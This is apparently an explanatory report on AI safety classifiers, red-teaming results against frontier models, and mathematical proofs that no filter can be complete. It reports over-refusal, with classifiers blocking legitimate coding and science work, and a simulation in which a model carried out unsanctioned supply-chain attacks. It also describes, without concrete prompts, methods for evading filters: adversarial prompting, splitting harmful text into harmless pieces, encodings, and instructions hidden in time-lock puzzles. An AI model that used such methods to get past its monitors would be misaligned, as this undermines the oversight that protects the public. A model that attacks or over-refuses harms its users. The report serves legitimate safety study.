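*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduces that extra computation with a two-stage design. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads and writes. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no work. The probe can be oversensitive because it doesn't refuse anything itself, but passes suspicious exchanges to the second stage, a small language model that reads the request and the answer together. The final score is a weighted average of the two stages' scores, which works better than either alone because the stages tend to make different mistakes.

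A trial ran in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The design needed about a fortieth of the computing power of a single classifier that reads every exchange in full.

Cunningham and colleagues' new system refused 0.05% of requests, about a third less than the 0.073% their comparison table gives for the older type of system. They also contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests a fall of almost nine-tenths. Two intermediate designs in the table refused fewer than 0.04% of requests. The new system's bigger achievement is the saving in computation, though it also held up best against the people hired to attack it.

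The 0.05% figure is for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few people ask about. Harmful cybersecurity requests are much harder to separate from ordinary work, because programmers routinely look for faults in code. Anthropic reported that all of Fable 5's new classifiers together blocked requests in under 5% of sessions at launch. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one session can contain many requests. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, the 5% also includes blocks of harmful requests, so it is an upper limit on false alarms.

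### The four categories for Fable 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the safety report published with the models, describes the same two-stage design for cybersecurity. In one test, a model had to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs. The test stated the task openly, so the result is weak evidence of how well the safeguards catch users who disguise what they want. The flag also came after an average of 27 turns, when a typical run was well under way.

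After Fable 5's return in July, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't stop.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in tests), writing exploits, finding flaws that other public models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
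| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

The first category contains work that helps attackers far more than defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders also regularly do some of this work, such as evading antivirus software, but blocks it anyway because the potential harm is so high.

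Most of the safety margin lies in the low-risk category, and Anthropic made that margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In the invented table, this would be a move towards the bottom row. A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the boundary gets answers only to requests that were probably harmless.

A safeguard needs a wider margin if users can see when it acts. Fable 5 launched with another classifier, for requests about building frontier AI models, that acted without telling the user. Anthropic dropped the secrecy within days and apologised. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, whereas invisible ones can aim at a narrower target and cause very few false alarms. Anthropic decided that users' right to know mattered more and accepted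 a less precise filter.

Two of the boundaries in the list are hard to apply. Whether finding a flaw counts as high-risk depends on whether other widely available models could find it too. The classifier often has to act before the model has found anything, and the right answer changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

The other difficulty is that Anthropic placed the behaviour in Amazon's report within the safety margin. That fits the flaw-finding but not the exploit code, because the list puts exploit development in the high-risk category. Weaker models produced the same exploit, which is a good argument that the uplift was small, but the published category doesn't make an exception for easy exploits.

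### What users found after the return

When Anthropic added its new classifier on 30 June, it admitted that routine coding and debugging would trigger more false alarms. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that within days some users complained that coding was more restricted and that basic biology questions were blocked. Anthropic replied on X that some routine coding tasks would go to Opus 4.8 and that it would try to get better at separating misuse from legitimate requests in the coming weeks.

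The complaints about coding match the extra false alarms that Anthropic admitted its June fix would cause. The complaints about biology probably have another cause, since the new classifier dealt with cybersecurity. Anthropic had said on 9 June that Fable 5 would, for the time being, pass most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Users had only three days to discover this before the model went offline.

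In independent tests reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, the safeguards cut Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. Because these are exam questions, nearly all of the blocks behind that drop must have been false alarms. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of those diverted to it. The combined pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks.

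Anthropic has since narrowed the biology filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, published on 7 August 2026, reports that an update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Most of the earlier fallbacks had therefore kept Fable 5 from answering requests that Anthropic was willing to let it answer two months later.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, says the new model has a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because it is better at hacking. Its classifiers nevertheless cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, though they are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in cybersecurity. A wider margin can coincide with fewer false alarms because retraining can make a classifier's scores more accurate, while changing the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing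 the other.

By November, safeguards seemed to hinder scientific work only slightly on at least one test. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks. The two share the same underlying model, and Anthropic attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards.

### The same request from a defender and an attacker

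Better training can't remove every false alarm, because some harmless requests are identical to harmful ones, as Amazon's finding illustrated. If a program's owner and a thief send the same request, a classifier that uses only the text has to treat them alike, so it will be wrong about one of them at any threshold.

According to Anthropic's account of high-risk requests, legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Users can easily claim to be authorised, but these claims can't be verified. The September system card reports that Mythos 5.1 accepted such claims somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

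The content of a request sometimes hints at whether the user is an attacker or a defender. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, which is what programmers write, but its classifiers block the same search in compiled programs, which are what customers receive. People who have the source code are more often its owners, and attackers frequently have only the compiled version. This rule of thumb is sensible but has exceptions. Anyone can download the source code of open-source software, and some defenders need to examine compiled programs they bought.

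Behaviour over time gives more information than one request does, because an attacker can spread a project over many conversations, none of which looks alarming. This is one reason Anthropic stores all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, even when customers reach them through another company's cloud. Anthropic says it logs every time an employee looks at the data, also uses the data to find false alarms, and doesn't train new models on it.

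The rule overrode existing contracts under which Anthropic stored no customer data, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. A hospital or law firm might have good reasons to insist on such a contract. Anthropic has since announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that keeps the data on the customer's own infrastructure and monitors them there automatically. Until it is ready, Anthropic is letting some customers keep their zero-retention agreements.

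### Checking the person instead of the text

If the text of a request doesn't show who is asking, a company can find out separately. In an account on the security site AppSec Santa (2026), a researcher describes how Claude blocked a piece of work one morning and Anthropic approved the researcher for wider access that afternoon. The work was the same, but Anthropic now knew who was doing it.

Project Glasswing started on this principle in April, and its members later received Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Amazon's cloud business among the first partners, alongside more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software.

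In October Anthropic opened a wider scheme with three levels, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and checking whether reported flaws are real. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development, and allows at most 75 users per organisation. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows at most 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, remain forbidden at every level.

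Applicants have to prove who they are. An individual shows a physical passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company gives its registration number, and if it wants Red Team Access, it also needs evidence of its work, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares this to the "know your customer" checks that US law requires of banks. Some criminals hold bank accounts despite those checks, which suggests that the method has limits. An identity check makes it easier to trace an abuser afterwards, but it can't show what an approved person will do.

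An attacker who takes over an approved account gains its privileges, so Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication, and the higher access levels require a kind that resists phishing. Keys that let software log in must expire within seven days, and from 15 December even the lowest level will stop accepting them. If an organisation exceeds its seat limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic can check some of these requirements in its own systems, but it relies on the organisation's word for others, such as background checks on staff.

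Strict checks also keep out people with good reasons for access. Independent researchers can get only the lowest level of access, and only on a paid plan. To reach the second level, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a year-old business registration, at least two certified testers and recent evidence of client work. In an October version of *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic said it also considers the legal environment where an organisation operates, including the risk that someone could force the organisation to share its access. Anthropic may therefore refuse a defender because of the country they work in. Approved users may still have some permitted work refused or blocked.

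OpenAI runs a similar programme. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) says that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also compete on access to models. A firm that fails Anthropic's checks may lose business to one that passes, even if it is no worse at its job.

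Anthropic has tried to reach some of the people left out by giving them the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how Claude Security, a product for its Enterprise customers, does this. Mythos 5 scans a customer's code in the background and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer can't ask it for anything else, such as an exploit. This removes most of the opportunity for a jailbreak, but it still depends on customers scanning only code they own, because an attacker would find a list of unrepaired flaws just as useful.

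## What testers have found when they try to jailbreak frontier models

Companies and governments test a model's safeguards by asking people to break them, which is called red-teaming. The testers get a list of things the model should refuse, try to make it do them anyway, and report what worked so the company can block it. Some testers are the company's own staff, others work for private security firms or government bodies such as UK AISI, and some are outsiders who get a reward for each jailbreak they report.

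Testers' results are hard to compare. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's testing, Davies (2025) pointed out that social media posts make models look very easy to break, while some company papers make them look hard to break. Much of the difference comes from what access the testers had and what they counted as a success.

### Access, and what counts as success

A tester with only a customer's access sees an answer or a refusal and has to guess which safeguard caused it. Companies can show trusted testers much more. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), UK AISI could read the exact policy applied by the monitor and the reasoning of the monitor itself, which is a separate AI model that decides which answers to block. It also learned immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Real attackers have none of this information. They have the most freedom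 with models whose weights anyone can download, and Davies reported much less progress in protecting those.

The easiest success for a tester is getting a model to give a single forbidden answer. Davies's team looks for universal jailbreaks, which by its definition must work consistently enough to carry someone through a harmful project that takes many exchanges with the model. OpenAI first checks whether a method draws out prohibited answers on several examples, then runs the promising methods on long hacking benchmarks.

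These benchmarks also show whether a jailbreak makes a model less competent, as some do. One that OpenAI found by automated search had almost no such effect. With the safeguards set to monitor but not block, the jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. With blocking switched on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI added further protections it solved none.

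OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work for only one task. It argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges, so the work increases steeply for an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each one. If a method gets past the safeguards in 90% of exchanges and the first block ends the attempt, a task of 50 exchanges would succeed with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The real figure would be higher because attackers can often rephrase a blocked step. Even so, a screenshot of one bad answer is weak evidence that the model could help with a whole attack.

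### UK AISI's results up to the end of 2025

By December 2025, Davies's team had spent two years testing models from most of the leading companies and had jailbroken every model it tried. Davies measured the strength of safeguards by how long the team needed to break them. One model took about 10 minutes, and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a gap of this size as a 40-fold difference in expert effort, but says it applies only to certain categories of malicious request.

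On a single model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about 10 minutes to get other kinds of harmful content. Companies had put most of their work into preventing biological misuse. The time also varied by developer, with some companies' latest models taking about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

Davies found that more capable models were only slightly better at resisting jailbreaks. He compared models' scores on the GPQA science questions with their resistance to attacks in a public competition that UK AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan. Differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Some researchers had expected jailbreaks to disappear as models became intelligent enough to recognise them, but Davies attributed most of the progress to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers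 and extra training.

Davies called time "a pretty rough metric". The team broke the 10-minute model with a public attack it already knew, so that figure measures how quickly experts could apply an existing method. The seven hours presumably included the search for a new one. Times also depend on the testers' skill and access, and a figure of six hours could mean six hours of work by one person or by a whole team.

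Luck matters too, because each figure usually describes one success. If the time to a first jailbreak followed an exponential distribution, as waits for random events often do, a single success after six hours would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average anywhere from under two hours to more than 200. A difference between five hours and seven would therefore be almost no evidence that the later model was stronger. The jump from 10 minutes to seven hours is too big to dismiss as luck, because under the same assumption two equally strong models would produce a gap that large in the later one's favour only about once in 40 comparisons.

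### Three models in the first half of 2026

UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. UK AISI couldn't confirm that the final safeguards, which customers received, were effective, because the version it was given to test had a configuration problem.

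Anthropic says testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. That total combines work by the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff, with UK AISI contributing a small share. The Stack quotes a post by Davies saying that he and a colleague, Giorgi Giglemiani, needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got malicious answers to single questions. In two more days, they extended it so that it sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task. Davies called this "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak".

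Testers needed a few hours to get single answers and two more days to partly succeed on longer tasks, which fits OpenAI's argument about long attacks. Anthropic evidently didn't count this as a universal jailbreak, though a method that gets malicious answers to a range of single questions might pass OpenAI's first screening test for one.

GPT-5.6 came out in July, and its safeguards did worse against UK AISI. In each round of testing, UK AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI changed the system in response. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round before launch, often within hours. Some of them worked throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without making the model less capable. Four private firms also tested the model for more than a month. OpenAI says it fixed everything the firms found and worked to reproduce and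 block the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported. UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

These results don't reliably show that GPT-5.6 is weaker than Fable 5. UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds with an unusually good view of its safeguards, but it had only a few days with Fable 5 and was still making progress when it reported. CAISI judged Fable 5's safeguards favourably but didn't give a time or success rate to compare with UK AISI's figures.

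### GPT-6 Astra

In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested the protections.

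OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results of testing the model on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. The classifiers and monitors were switched off, so the test covers only the model's own refusals.

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% refused | 79.8% | 91.5% |
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 85.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 81.3% | 98.2% |

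The improvement was probably smaller than it looks in the table. OpenAI had other AI models write the prompts to defeat its earlier models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to do badly. OpenAI also trained Astra on attacks of this general kind, although half the prompts came from an attacker not used in the training. Astra did better than earlier models in a separate test against attackers that adjust their approach during a conversation. That test is better evidence because its attackers were quite different from the ones used in training.

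The middle column supports Davies's claim that robustness comes from investment. GPT-6 Sol is cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol and about as good at hacking, yet it refused far more of the jailbreak prompts. Capability can't explain that difference, so the new training probably does.

Some of the improvement made the model less useful to honest users. SecureBio, an outside group, tested the models with all their safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of dangerous biology requests, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed only 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol.

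Four private firms then tried to jailbreak Astra with its safeguards on, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A qualifying jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies prohibit, and OpenAI also checked how much of the model's ability remained after the jailbreak. OpenAI's own testers did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them.

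OpenAI's staff may have succeeded where the firms didn't because they had more access. Much of the internal testing used the model's private reasoning and the internal policies, while the firms were told which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. Outside testers of GPT-5.6 could also read the monitor's reasoning, but the Astra card doesn't mention such access. The firms' failure is therefore partly evidence that Astra is stronger, but perhaps they also failed partly because they saw less.

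The card's section on jailbreak testing doesn't include a test by UK AISI, whose team had broken the previous model in every round. AISI reported in a September entry in *Updates on AISI's work* that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. That result concerns what Astra does without being asked, so it doesn't show how well the model resists a user who wants help with an attack.

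### What it means when testers find nothing

If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate, then 1,000 hours without a discovery, as in Fable 5's bug bounty, is fairly good evidence that finding one takes more than 333 hours on average. If the average were 333 hours, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours would be e^−3, or about 5%.

The calculation treats every hour as equal, but UK AISI's work on Fable 5 shows that this is wrong. Two specialists got part of the way in a few hours, while other people spent hundreds of hours without getting as far. A hundred people who each try for ten hours will also miss an attack that takes one person 40 hours to develop. A reader judging a claim that nobody found anything needs to know who the testers were, how long each of them worked and what they could see, more than the total number of hours.

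A failed search is also evidence only against the kind of jailbreak the testers were looking for. Fable 5's testers looked for a universal jailbreak, so their failure to find one was no evidence that narrow ones like Amazon's didn't exist.

Claims of success also need checking. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) states as fact that the model's restrictions were bypassed. But when one researcher announced a jailbreak shortly after launch, Anthropic examined the examples and disputed them, as Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek. Anthropic said that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the answers, and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. The first point is plausible, since Fable 5 passed flagged requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, and a user could easily mistake one model's answer for the other's. The second depends on Anthropic's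 judgement of what is harmful, and the company had an interest in the result.

### Machines that search for jailbreaks

Expert testers are scarce, so companies increasingly use software to look for jailbreaks. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, measured on an Nvidia A100 chip, to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. That is equivalent to running 1,000 of these chips for about a month, and would cost about $1.4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. For Astra, OpenAI reports about 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of the search. That figure excludes the computing power used by the attacking models, which had also become more efficient, so the lower number doesn't mean that OpenAI tried less hard.

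Outside researchers have also run automated searches for jailbreaks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested the two models on 7,826 harmful requests, using four families of automated attack and hundreds of thousands of attempts. Three other AI models voted on whether each apparent success was real. Both models resisted most attacks. Attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way almost never worked any more, and most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies. A test that only replays old jailbreaks would therefore make both models look safer than they are.

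In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Experts may take months to invent such a technique, but they can then use it on the next model with much less work. The time experts need to find a jailbreak could therefore fall even while safeguards improve, so reports of that time would also need to include the computing power used and the number of attempts.

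Automation may help defenders more than attackers, at least for models that run on a company's own servers. A company can search its own system without limit and replay every known jailbreak after each update, as OpenAI did with Astra. An outside attacker must pay for each attempt and risks losing an account each time a classifier flags one. But a company's search finds only what its methods are good at finding. UK AISI did not find GPT-5.6 hard to break, even after OpenAI's 700,000 GPU-hours of searching and a month of work by four firms.

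### Whether attacks are becoming more expensive

One could read this record as steady progress or as an unbroken series of defeats for developers. A public trick that once worked in 10 minutes now usually fails, Astra refuses most of the prompts that jailbroke its predecessors, and four experienced firms couldn't produce a serious jailbreak of it. But UK AISI had jailbroken every model it tested by the end of 2025, then jailbroke GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and partly succeeded against Fable 5 within days.

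The time UK AISI needed to jailbreak frontier models did not keep rising in 2026. It took more than seven hours to jailbreak the stronger model in Davies's comparison and six hours for GPT-5.5, and it jailbroke GPT-5.6 "within hours". However, the figures may cover different kinds of harm, and the 2026 tests were about cybersecurity, where dangerous requests are harder to recognise. On deliberately difficult test sets, OpenAI's monitoring for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones.

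The testers have also improved. Davies said his team met each advance by defenders with more sophisticated attacks, and he thought the field was "a long way from cracking it". If defenders and attackers improve at the same pace, finding a jailbreak takes as long as before, even though an attacker using last year's methods would now fail. This seems the most likely explanation of the figures. It would mean that safeguards stop many more amateurs than they did in 2025, but the best specialists can still get through in a day or so if they can see in detail how the system works.

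None of these tests timed a capable criminal with an ordinary customer account, which is the case that matters most for a public release. Such a person would probably need longer than UK AISI, because they would have less information and more to fear from account bans, but nobody has measured how much longer. OpenAI says in the Astra card that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model built on deep learning, and that it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

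## Mathematical arguments that no filter can be complete

OpenAI's statement that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model built on deep learning is based on experience. Since 2023, several research groups have tried to prove similar claims. Their proofs are about idealised models, so how far the results apply to a real model depends on how closely it matches the idealised one.

A filter that blocks everything never lets a harmful answer through, so every proof must also require the filter to be useful. The most anyone can prove is that complete safety is incompatible with some degree of usefulness. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, set a demanding requirement. They call a filter sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. Other researchers require only that the filter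 pass most ordinary prompts, and an impossibility proof is stronger when it requires less usefulness.

### Behaviour that training makes rare

Safety training usually makes harmful answers rare without making them impossible. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will make those answers common again.

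Each sentence has a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the model is treated as a mixture of two sources of text: P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊. The bad source, P₋, produces sentences with an average score of γ or lower, where γ is negative, whatever the prompt. Its weight, α, is its share of the mixture before anyone types a prompt, and safety training makes α small. The number β measures how easily the two sources can be told apart by their text. On average, each sentence typical of the bad source raises the logarithm of the odds that the text comes from that source by more than β.

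The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which source is writing. After n sentences typical of the bad source, the odds that it is the writer are roughly α × e^(βn), so it becomes the more likely source once n passes ln(1/α)/β. The full theorem is that for any small ε, a prompt of (1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) sentences can bring the model's average score below γ + ε.

Because the relationship is logarithmic, making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer lengthens the prompt an attacker needs by only ln(1,000)/β, or 6.9/β sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β lies between 5 and 20 for models of Meta's Llama family, so this adds less than a sentence and a half. Generating 1,000 answers and showing the user only the best-behaved one has the same effect on prompt length. A fixed instruction that the developer places before every conversation can do more, because the attacker's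 prompt has to grow in proportion to the instruction's length.

In an experiment on Llama 2 13B chat, Wolf and colleagues estimated values implying that a prompt of about three sentences would elicit bad behaviour, close to the length they observed. They also found that β was about five times as high after safety training as before it. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

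The mixture is a weak assumption, since any probability distribution can be split into two parts. The stronger assumption is that one part behaves badly under every prompt and stays distinct from the rest. That seems plausible for a tone or an opinion, such as the agreeableness and hostility to immigration tested in the experiments. It is less obvious for help with a cyberattack, which takes skill as well as willingness and may run over dozens of exchanges. Wolf and colleagues also couldn't extract the bad part from a real model, so they substituted a copy trained to misbehave.

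The theorem also doesn't include a filter. A classifier that reads the prompt would receive several sentences of typically bad text, which its developers trained it to recognise. So the theorem is a good reason not to rely on safety training alone, but it doesn't apply to the combination of training and classifiers that protects Fable 5.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tried to extend the argument to that combination. They started with training that rescales the probabilities of a model's outputs but never reduces any of them to zero. Almost by definition, harmful outputs that were possible before such training are still possible afterwards, though a probability of 10^−50 would satisfy the definition and have no practical effect. They then added filters with limited computing power to a range of models. The rate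 of harmful outputs fell as the filters got more computation, but levelled off above zero. However, they identified harmful outputs by keywords, so some of those that remained may have been harmless text that contained the keywords.

### Judging a program by what it will do

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) divides the rules a filter can enforce into syntactic and semantic. A syntactic rule is about the text itself, such as a ban on certain phrases, and a computer can always check it. A semantic rule is about what the text means or does. For programs, the paper applies Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s. By this theorem, no algorithm can correctly answer, for every program, a question about what the program does, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

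In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) gives the example of a gatekeeper that has to decide from the code alone whether a program will ever "open the safe". One program searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe only if it finds one. This program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote. The same method works for any question of whether a computation ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer all such questions.

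It is harder to prove that a program is safe than that it is unsafe. If a program opens the safe, someone who watches it long enough will see this happen and can prove the violation. But a program that has run for a thousand steps without opening the safe could still open it on the next. Pérez-Acle proved that no rulebook whose verdicts a machine can check will clear every program that never opens the safe without also clearing one that does.

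Amer and colleagues proved that if a model can produce any finite text, an exact filter, which blocks every forbidden text and no others, exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids. One direction of the proof is short, because an exact filter would itself be such an algorithm. If no such algorithm exists, every filter that blocks all the forbidden texts also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

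Real models can only give answers of limited length, which removes the theorem's main premise. The number of possible answers is then finite, so a table with the right verdict for each one exists in principle. The table would be useless in practice, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of 1,000 tokens it would need 10^5,000 entries. Glukhov and colleagues concede that undecidability doesn't technically apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but they point to the long struggle to detect computer viruses as a sign that the difficulty is real.

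Pérez-Acle's treatment of time limits is more informative. If a rule covers only the first T steps of a program, a checker can always decide whether the program obeys it, for instance by running it for T steps in isolation. But any checker that is always right must spend nearly T steps on some programs, which is practical for a script that runs for two seconds but not for a program meant to run for months.

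A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still be wrong in only a tiny share of its verdicts. Amer and colleagues proved that for any policy and any fixed pattern of outputs, some filter blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks only an arbitrarily small share of permitted outputs. They proved only that this filter exists, and there is no general method for finding it. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs and found that the hard cases come from adversaries and rarely turn up by chance, so their rarity in random tests offers little reassurance to a company with adversaries among its customers.

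A gatekeeper can also admit only programs that come with a proof of safety, similar to the machine-checked proofs for the 123 open-source libraries, so that it doesn't have to judge every program. It will reject some safe programs because they lack a proof, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

### Codes, and harmless pieces

Glukhov and colleagues prove a second theorem for answers of limited length. They assume that a forbidden text remains forbidden when it is encoded reversibly, as long as the recipient can decode it. The filter's only input is the model's answer, which doesn't reveal which code, if any, the recipient has in mind. For any answer, some code turns a forbidden text into exactly that answer. A consistent filter must therefore pass everything or block everything.

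The proof assumes that the model can apply any encoding without error and never refuses to, and that the filter doesn't see the request. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover filters that do see it, and Anthropic's 2026 classifiers read the request and the answer together.

Its definition of a forbidden text is also so broad that even a birthday card would count as a possible set of bomb-making instructions. Amer and colleagues avoid this by treating the forbidden outputs as a fixed set of texts and analysing separately what a recipient might do with them.

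Glukhov and colleagues' argument about harmless pieces needs much less mathematics. They write a harmful text as w = S(e₁, …, eₙ), where the e's are parts and S is the plan for assembling them. A filter that checks one conversation at a time never receives the whole text if the user collects the parts in separate conversations. In the extreme case, two permitted answers are enough to convey any text one bit at a time, so only a system with a single possible answer would be immune. The theorem doesn't account for the number of requests this takes. At eight bits per character, a text of 10,000 characters would take 80,000 requests, which a company that monitors its accounts would probably notice.

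A user who assembles the pieces has to know how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model that prints the letters of the alphabet has supplied the parts of every harmful text without helping anyone write one. The argument's importance therefore depends on how much of the difficulty lies in making the parts rather than combining them, which has to be judged case by case. Someone who can already design a complex cyberattack but writes code slowly would gain a lot from harmless-looking parts, while a beginner would gain little.

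### Filters weaker than the model

Classifiers usually have to use much less compute than the model they protect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to show how this gap can make a filter fail.

For a filter to count as useful, Ball and colleagues require only that it accept, with high probability, innocent prompts drawn from a large and varied supply. They proved that for any such supply, there is a language model and a way of writing harmful prompts for it such that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

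The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and colleagues introduced in 1996. Locking a message in one is quick, but opening it takes a set amount of computation, and using many computers at once doesn't make it faster. Nobody has proved that such puzzles exist, but cryptographers believe they do because they know of no shortcut for certain long calculations.

In outline, the attacker in the proof hides a harmful instruction in a puzzle that looks like a string of random digits. A program that generates varied innocent prompts needs random digits to choose the words, and the attacker gives it the puzzle instead. The resulting prompt reads like any other. The model in the proof recovers the digits and has time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't have time. A fast filter that could distinguish these prompts from innocent ones would also break the puzzle,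 which the proof assumes can't be done that quickly.

The main weakness is that Ball and colleagues built the model specifically for this argument. It looks for hidden puzzles in ordinary prompts and obeys what it finds, and they admit that this behaviour may be contrived. They answer that an outsider who can't inspect a model needs a filter that works for every possible model, so one counterexample is enough. This is convincing for a regulator who has to filter somebody else's sealed system, but much less so for a developer who trained the model and can study it from the inside. The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), concludes that government auditors should have access to models' internals, including the weights.

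They also warn against dismissing contrived examples. In 2016, thieves stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that security researchers had once regarded as a theoretical curiosity. Cryptography has had enough similar cases to make the warning fair, but we can't infer from them whether Fable 5 has a comparable flaw.

Ball and colleagues proved that for every weak filter there is some model it fails to protect. It doesn't follow that a weak filter fails to protect every model. Popular accounts have gone further. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) concludes that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology.

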